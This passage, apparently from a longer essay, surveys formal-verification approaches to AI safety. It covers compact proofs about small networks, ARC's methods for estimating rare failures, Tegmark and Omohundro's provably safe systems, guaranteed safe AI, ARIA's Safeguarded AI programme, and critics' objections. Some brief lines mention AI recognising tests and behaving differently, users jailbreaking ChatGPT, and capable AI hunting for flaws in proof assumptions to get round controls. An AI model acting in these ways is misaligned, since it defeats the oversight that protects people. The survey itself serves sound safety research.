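None of these proofs was checked by a proof assistant. In a podcast interview, *40* (Filan, 2025), Gross, who helps develop Rocq, said that the program was written in PyTorch and the general argument was on paper, though both could be done in a proof assistant. The general argument is about exact real numbers, while the program and the networks use rounded ones, and Gross and colleagues left bounding the difference to future work. The results therefore combine mathematical proofs with ordinary computer calculations, and the trusted base includes PyTorch, the processor's arithmetic and the people who checked the argument on paper.

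### From toy tasks to language models

Later work applied the method to networks that add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2, and to networks that combine elements of a group. The clock networks have an extra kind of layer, which in effect estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin boxes. Gross told Filan that the guarantees for these networks were rather weak because the researchers don't know why the boxes' errors cancel as well as they do. For the group networks, a more detailed explanation gave a better guarantee with a proof of the same length. Researchers reused the techniques for bounding errors across tasks but still had to devise a separate explanation for each.

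*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this step for language models. A crosscoder is a second network that learns to describe the activity in all of a model's layers as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. The proof would check features and pairs of features instead of whole inputs, and bound how far the crosscoder's description is from the real model. The researchers tried this on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. They got a meaningful bound within a single layer, but none for the whole model.

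A large part of the problem is that errors grow from layer to layer. If each layer can double a difference in its input, an error of 0.01 can reach about 10 after ten layers, and each layer adds errors of its own. Interactions between features add further errors. The researchers therefore trained some crosscoders to rely on one dominant feature at each unit. Keeping only that feature preserved about 60% of a layer's performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

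*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, September 2026) proved bounds for individual layers of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Researchers often explain such a model using a simpler stand-in for each layer, whose features have labels that people can read. Ladner and Althoff used a network verifier to bound how much the stand-in can differ from the real layer over a region of inputs built from versions of a sentence with synonyms. The gaps were large, especially in later layers. Retraining one layer's stand-in with verification in mind reduced the bound by about 90%.

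A proof about all of GPT-2 would have to show that every possible output of one layer lies within the region verified for the next. For the layer studied most closely, that region was still about five times too small. Even after retraining, only two or three of the 20 strongest features could be proved to stay among the strongest when synonyms were substituted. GPT-2's sensitivity to synonyms may partly explain this, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its prediction of the next word in 21% of cases. Lean checked the mathematical arguments behind the method, but the verifier that calculated the bounds ran outside Lean.

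Other recent guarantees are narrower. One guarantee in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is that the tokens receiving the most attention stay the same under small changes to one input. *BlockCert* (2025) describes certificates that record how closely simplified copies of a transformer's layers matched the originals on a given set of prompts. Neither kind of certificate covers the model's behavior on unrelated prompts.

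### Estimates instead of proofs

If worst-case bounds are too pessimistic, researchers can instead estimate the typical effect of the noise. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the 2024 project, is developing such methods. It is mainly interested in rare failures. Suppose a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion. A million random tests would have a 99.9% chance of missing it. ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes using the network's structure to estimate the risk far better than random tests can.

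*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method for calculating the average output of a simple type of network without running it. For wide networks, the result is more accurate than random sampling with the same amount of computing. But the networks had random weights, which have known statistics, whereas training creates patterns that the estimate has to take into account. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* calls the result an early step, and the researchers are now trying to extend it to trained networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* presents trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that still lack a full explanation.

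An estimate can also be wrong about a particular network. A proof assistant could certify that a program calculated the estimate correctly, but that would not guarantee that the estimate is accurate.

### Does a short proof exist?

There is some reason to expect short proofs. The networks in the 2024 study were right on nearly all unseen sequences, so they must treat many sequences the same way. A proof can use that regularity to cover those sequences together.

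The difficulty is that a network may work reliably without any short reason why its errors stay small. Gross and colleagues suspect that this is common. In the interview, Gross said that nearly all of the work in the proofs goes into bounding the difference between the real network and the idealised one, and little goes into showing that the idealised network gives the right answers.

Even a very good proof has to include a pass over the weights, so its length can't fall much below the number of parameters. Gross's target length is the number of parameters plus the number of inputs in the dataset, whereas running the model on every input takes roughly the product of the two. With a billion parameters and a billion inputs, the target is two billion steps, compared with a billion billion for running every input.

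AI agents might find explanations that people have missed. They can now prove theorems that nobody had proved, and they have a clear target in shorter proofs with stronger guarantees. However, better search helps only if a short proof exists. For mathematicians' theorems, a published proof had usually shown that one did before the agents began, but for large trained networks, nobody yet knows whether one does.

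### Networks trained to be provable

Researchers can also change the network to make proofs easier. In 2025 Gross did not expect useful compact proofs about deployed language models as they are, but he saw no fundamental obstacle if developers were willing to retrain them for the purpose. The 2024 experiments give some support. For proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be better when the network's attention was closer to the simple pattern. When the researchers removed one of the noisy components, average accuracy didn't fall.

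Noise that does nothing is easy to train away, but in a larger network, what looks like noise in one calculation may be essential to another. For example, a model may store thousands of concepts as directions that are almost at right angles, so that they barely interfere. If the directions are more or less random, a proof may have to check every pair, about 50 million for 10,000 concepts. Gross suggests arranging the directions systematically, so that one argument covers all the pairs. Nobody knows how much this would reduce a large language model's performance. Image classifiers trained to be easy to verify were usually less accurate.

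### Replacing the network with a program

It may be easier to have an AI write a program and prove that the program is correct. The largest-number task is an extreme example. A program can go through the list and store the largest number so far. The proof uses the invariant that, after i numbers, the stored number is the largest of the first i. It takes a few lines and covers lists of every length, whereas the second strategy guarantees 95.3% accuracy for lists of exactly four numbers below 64. Gross prefers this approach for critical systems, partly because such a program is cheaper to run than a general language model.

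Filan objected that people still fly aircraft and direct air traffic, apparently because nobody has written a program that does these jobs as well as they do. A network might learn such a job without anyone being able to turn what it has learned into a program. Gross replied that future AI systems might both do the job and explain why their method is safe, perhaps even with a proof, but he expected this to be hard.

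## The proposal to require proofs of safety for advanced AI

Some researchers want to make such proofs a condition for running powerful AI. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that people can be sure of controlling AI systems more capable than themselves only if proofs limit what those systems can do. They start from the premise that no one, however intelligent, can prove a false statement or do something provably impossible. If an AI might be lying, people can ask it to prove that its plan is safe and check the proof with a small, simple program, such as an existing checker written in 300 lines of Python.

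### Proof-carrying code

In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, an AI first learns how to do a task. That AI, or another one, then turns what the first AI learned into an ordinary program and proves that the program meets a specification. A program that comes with such a proof is proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. People would write the specification with help from AI. AI could write the program and the proof, but not the proof checker.

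Hardware would enforce the rule. Processors would check a program's proof before running it, and DNA-synthesis machines and drones would not operate without proofs of safety. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to the approval of new drugs, except that enforcement would be automatic. They would apply the rule first to nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then to the processors that run advanced AI and the factories that make them.

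Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people deploy under this proposal will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify. Networks are easy to train because a training program can calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the result. Once training has found a good method, they argue, a conventional program could carry it out just as efficiently. That is true of finding the largest of four numbers, but it may not be true of everything networks can do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a physicist who can program a method for steering a rocket but not the method they use to recognise their own mother.

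Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that this is the only safe path uses Gödel's completeness theorem (not his incompleteness theorem). It implies that if a statement is true in every situation that a set of axioms allows, it has a proof from those axioms. Computers have a finite number of states, so they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. A sufficiently capable AI might find that way.

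This is correct for a finite machine that the axioms describe completely, but the proof may be far too long to write down, as it would be if it had to include a language model's computation on every possible input. So a system can be safe even if nobody can ever prove it, and failing to find a proof does not show that an attack exists. The argument does support the weaker conclusion that, without a proof, people can't rule out an attack they haven't thought of.

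In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro correctly forecast that AI might soon prove properties of programs much faster than people could. By the autumn of 2026, AI agents had done so for 123 compiled libraries. Nobody has yet turned a large language model into a conventional program with the same abilities.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a broader approach, which allows the AI to remain a neural network. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the co-authors. A guaranteed safe AI system, as they define it, needs three things:

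- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which shows that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right

Dalrymple and colleagues think testing can't provide enough confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its safety measures within a day. An AI might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Dalrymple and colleagues use bridges to show what theory can add. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but once engineers understood bridges better, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

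To see how the three parts fit together, suppose a neural network adjusts the power supply of a simplified electricity grid every second to keep the grid's frequency near 50 hertz. Let x be the frequency minus 50. In the world model, x becomes x + u + w one second later, where u is the effect of the adjustment and w is the effect of everything else, such as people switching on kettles. The model also includes the assumption that w is always between −0.1 and 0.1. The specification is that x must stay between −0.5 and 0.5.

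The network may be too complicated to verify, so a small program checks each adjustment the network proposes. If x + u would be between −0.4 and 0.4, the program allows the adjustment. Otherwise it replaces the adjustment with one that moves the frequency 0.1 hertz towards 50. If x starts between −0.5 and 0.5, then x + u is between −0.4 and 0.4 in both cases. Adding w can change this by at most 0.1, so the next x is between −0.5 and 0.5 again, and the specification holds forever.

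An engineer could write the equation, the limits and the small program in Lean, and Lean's kernel would check the proof. Omohundro recommends using tools like Lean this way to design systems that a specified class of adversaries provably can't break. But Lean can't check that w stays between −0.1 and 0.1 on the real grid. If a large power station suddenly fails, w may be well outside that range, and the theorem no longer applies.

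Dalrymple and colleagues would therefore also accept a limit on the probability of failure. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the specification will hold for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. At one step per second, a year has about 31.5 million steps, so 99% confidence that the grid will stay within its limits for a year requires ε to be no more than about one in three billion. That is roughly one violation of the world model per century. Nobody could establish this from a few years of records, so engineers would also need physical facts, such as the size of the largest power station that could fail.

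Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models and specifications by how rigorous they are. At the bottom of their scale for world models, the assumptions are only implicit in the training data. Higher up are models that AI proposes and experts fully audit, and above those are models proved to be consistent with the laws of physics. The scale for specifications runs from no specification, through hand-written rules for a few limited properties, to a complete account of everything people might want in every context. The grid's specification is a limited, hand-written rule, so a controller could satisfy it while cutting off power to a hospital.

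### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is a programme funded by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. David Dalrymple was the programme's first director. ARIA has committed £59 million to it, according to the agency's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme originally aimed to build what ARIA called a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027, but ARIA has already changed much of it.

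| Part of the programme | Original plan | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A language and platform for world models, specifications and proofs | Larger, with £18 million from the machine-learning budget |
| Machine learning | £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the necessary AI | Cancelled |
| Applications | AI with safety guarantees for energy networks, clinical trials and other physical uses | New funding for cybersecurity first; no second round for physical systems |

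Dalrymple has since become a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann now directs the programme. Her revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, gives two reasons for the changes. General AI models had improved faster than expected, so ARIA decided to build better tools for them instead of training special ones. The programme had also hoped to build an international consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. Such agreement had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient to powerful AI instead.

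ARIA also acknowledged that an assumption behind its original applications had turned out to be false. It had hoped that developers might not make AI with dangerous uses openly available. If anyone can use such a model directly, a safe version for power grids doesn't prevent someone from using the original for an attack, but better-secured computers help regardless of which AI the attacker has.

The work on physical systems has so far been mostly groundwork. In the project that ARIA highlights, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains. The team built a software library and mathematical models of these supply chains, and is now working with companies on AI tools. Ammann's plan cites the helicopter that ran seL4 as evidence that verified software can withstand skilled attackers, but that test long predates this programme.

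In a 2026 funding call, ARIA asked for the most ambitious security-critical systems that people can verify with today's AI. One set of teams would build the systems and another would try to break them. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project funded under this call and involving Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL. Keystone's researchers want to verify the software that runs language models for many customers at once. Several customers' requests often share one graphics processor, so a fault could reveal one customer's data to another or stop the service for everyone.

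### Can anyone model the physical world?

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs can't give strong guarantees about AI in the physical world. Physics, chemistry and biology lack anything like a complete set of formal rules. Even if they had one, people could rarely measure the starting conditions accurately enough to prove much. Dickson thinks engineers have understood these limits for decades, and is puzzled that advocates of formal verification mostly dismiss them.

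DNA synthesis is a good test of this objection. Tegmark and Omohundro describe a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus and hires a laboratory to make its DNA. Under their proposal, the design AI would refuse to produce anything not provably safe for humans. Such a proof would require a model of how any possible sequence might affect the human body. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect theory of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

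A commenter replied to Dickson that the actual proposal for DNA machines was narrower. A machine could, for example, refuse any order that contains a sequence from a list of known dangers or that lacks a valid signature from an authorised laboratory. Both conditions are exact, so a proof assistant could check that the machine's software enforces them. These checks would make an attack harder, but the theorem would still hold if the machine produced a new, unlisted virus for a laboratory with a valid signature. Tegmark and Omohundro propose both signature checks and proofs that designs are safe for humans, but the commenter's reply works only for narrow checks such as the signature check.

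Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes these beliefs explicit. Human behaviour is too complicated to predict exactly, but a model can specify a set of things that people might do, and the verifier can then prove that the system is safe for all of them. In the grid example, nobody has to predict when people will switch on their kettles. But a larger set makes the proof harder or impossible. If w could be as large as 0.6, no controller could guarantee that x stays between −0.5 and 0.5.

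They also argue that accurate models of the world must be possible, because an AI could be dangerous only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, which would require such a model. This is less convincing, because an AI with a harmful plan has to predict only what that plan will do, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything the AI might do. The AI's own model might also be a mass of weights that nobody can read, which would be of little use to auditors.

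### Can anyone specify harm?

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this is difficult for general systems. Suppose a developer wants to prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm may depend on the user's health, finances and plans, and people sometimes disagree about what counts as harm. The developer could instead try to prove that the chatbot never gives advice it believes to be harmful, but that would require a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs from its weights.

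Their answer is to replace "harm" with something more precise wherever possible. A specification for a self-driving car can include traffic rules, and one for an AI that designs drugs can limit how dangerous a molecule may be. Such substitutes work best when the AI has few ways to act. The grid's specification did not cover the hospital that loses power, but an engineer could add a rule about hospitals, and a grid controller has a limited number of switches. An AI that can write any message or program has far more ways to do harm without breaking any of the rules.

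Ammann expects that as AI writes more of the proofs, people's work will shift to the specifications and assumptions. The programme therefore funds tools that would help reviewers by finding edge cases and hidden assumptions. It also funds research on how people affected by a system could help decide which risks are acceptable, since a proof can't settle that.

### Does the proof describe the real machine?

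Dickson also objects that a proof about a machine is useful only if the machine people use matches the one in the proof, so somebody has to inspect the machine. An attacker could defeat the guarantee by replacing a chip or blocking a sensor, even if the theorem has no mistakes. A similar problem between organisations appears in Ammann's plan, where a regulator who receives a proof from a company needs a good reason to believe that it concerns the company's real system.

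Tegmark and Omohundro suggest sealing important hardware and surrounding it with sensors for temperature, pressure, radiation and other signs of tampering. If the sensors detected an intrusion, the device would erase its cryptographic keys and become useless to the attacker. They acknowledge that attackers could trigger this defence on purpose to disable the device. Ideally, they want proofs that the sensors would detect every physically possible attack, but they list this as an unsolved problem. Such proofs would also require a model of the physical world, so Dickson's first objection applies to them.

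The strictest version of the plan also requires worldwide cooperation. If processors in one country run AI only with a proof, developers can use processors from another. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but doubts that companies would give up general AI for it, because the verified software would not be competitive. Tegmark and Omohundro answer that efficient programs could eventually replace the neural networks, and that every maker of powerful hardware should have to enforce the proof requirement. ARIA's change of plan suggests that worldwide agreement is not close.

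### Infrastructure, controllers and general AI

People who argue about "provably safe AI" often disagree about what is to be verified. They may mean the software and hardware around an AI, a controller with one narrow job, or an AI that can do almost anything. The objections above are much stronger for some of these than for others.

Verifying the infrastructure is the least controversial option, because it requires no theory of harm and little knowledge of the AI. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July, ranks the formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. One reason it gives is that people may be unable to monitor everything AI agents do. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data centres that could protect AI models from the most capable governments. They would combine strictly separated compartments, one-way data connections,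 and formally verified protocols for communication between compartments.

With this kind of proof, nobody has to predict how an attacker will behave, an advantage that *Subversion Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* emphasises. seL4's integrity theorem, for example, holds even for programs written by an AI far more capable than seL4's designers, as long as its assumptions, including those about the hardware, are correct. Such an AI would presumably look for mistakes in those assumptions. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* makes a similar point by comparing computer security to Swiss cheese, in which a proof can make one slice solid but the others may still have holes.

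Narrow controllers require more assumptions, but engineers can often measure the quantities involved. A small program can check each command against a grid's frequency, for example, or a car's speed and braking rate. Defenders of guaranteed safe AI can fairly argue that this makes it unnecessary to verify the neural network, provided there is always a safe command to fall back on. Ammann's plan still treats neural networks that control whole power grids as a research problem, because a conventional proof of grid stability may be infeasible. It suggests using trained Lyapunov functions and similar certificates instead.

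Proving that a general AI is safe would require a specification of harm and a sufficiently detailed world model, and nobody has either. Proofs about even very small transformers also require a lot of resources. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* calls it "a nonstarter" to apply formal methods to the learned network itself, but supports using them for infrastructure. A small program that checks each action wouldn't be enough either, because many of a general AI's actions are messages to people. Verifying a data centre could guarantee that an AI sends messages only through an approved channel, but not that the messages won't persuade someone to do something disastrous.
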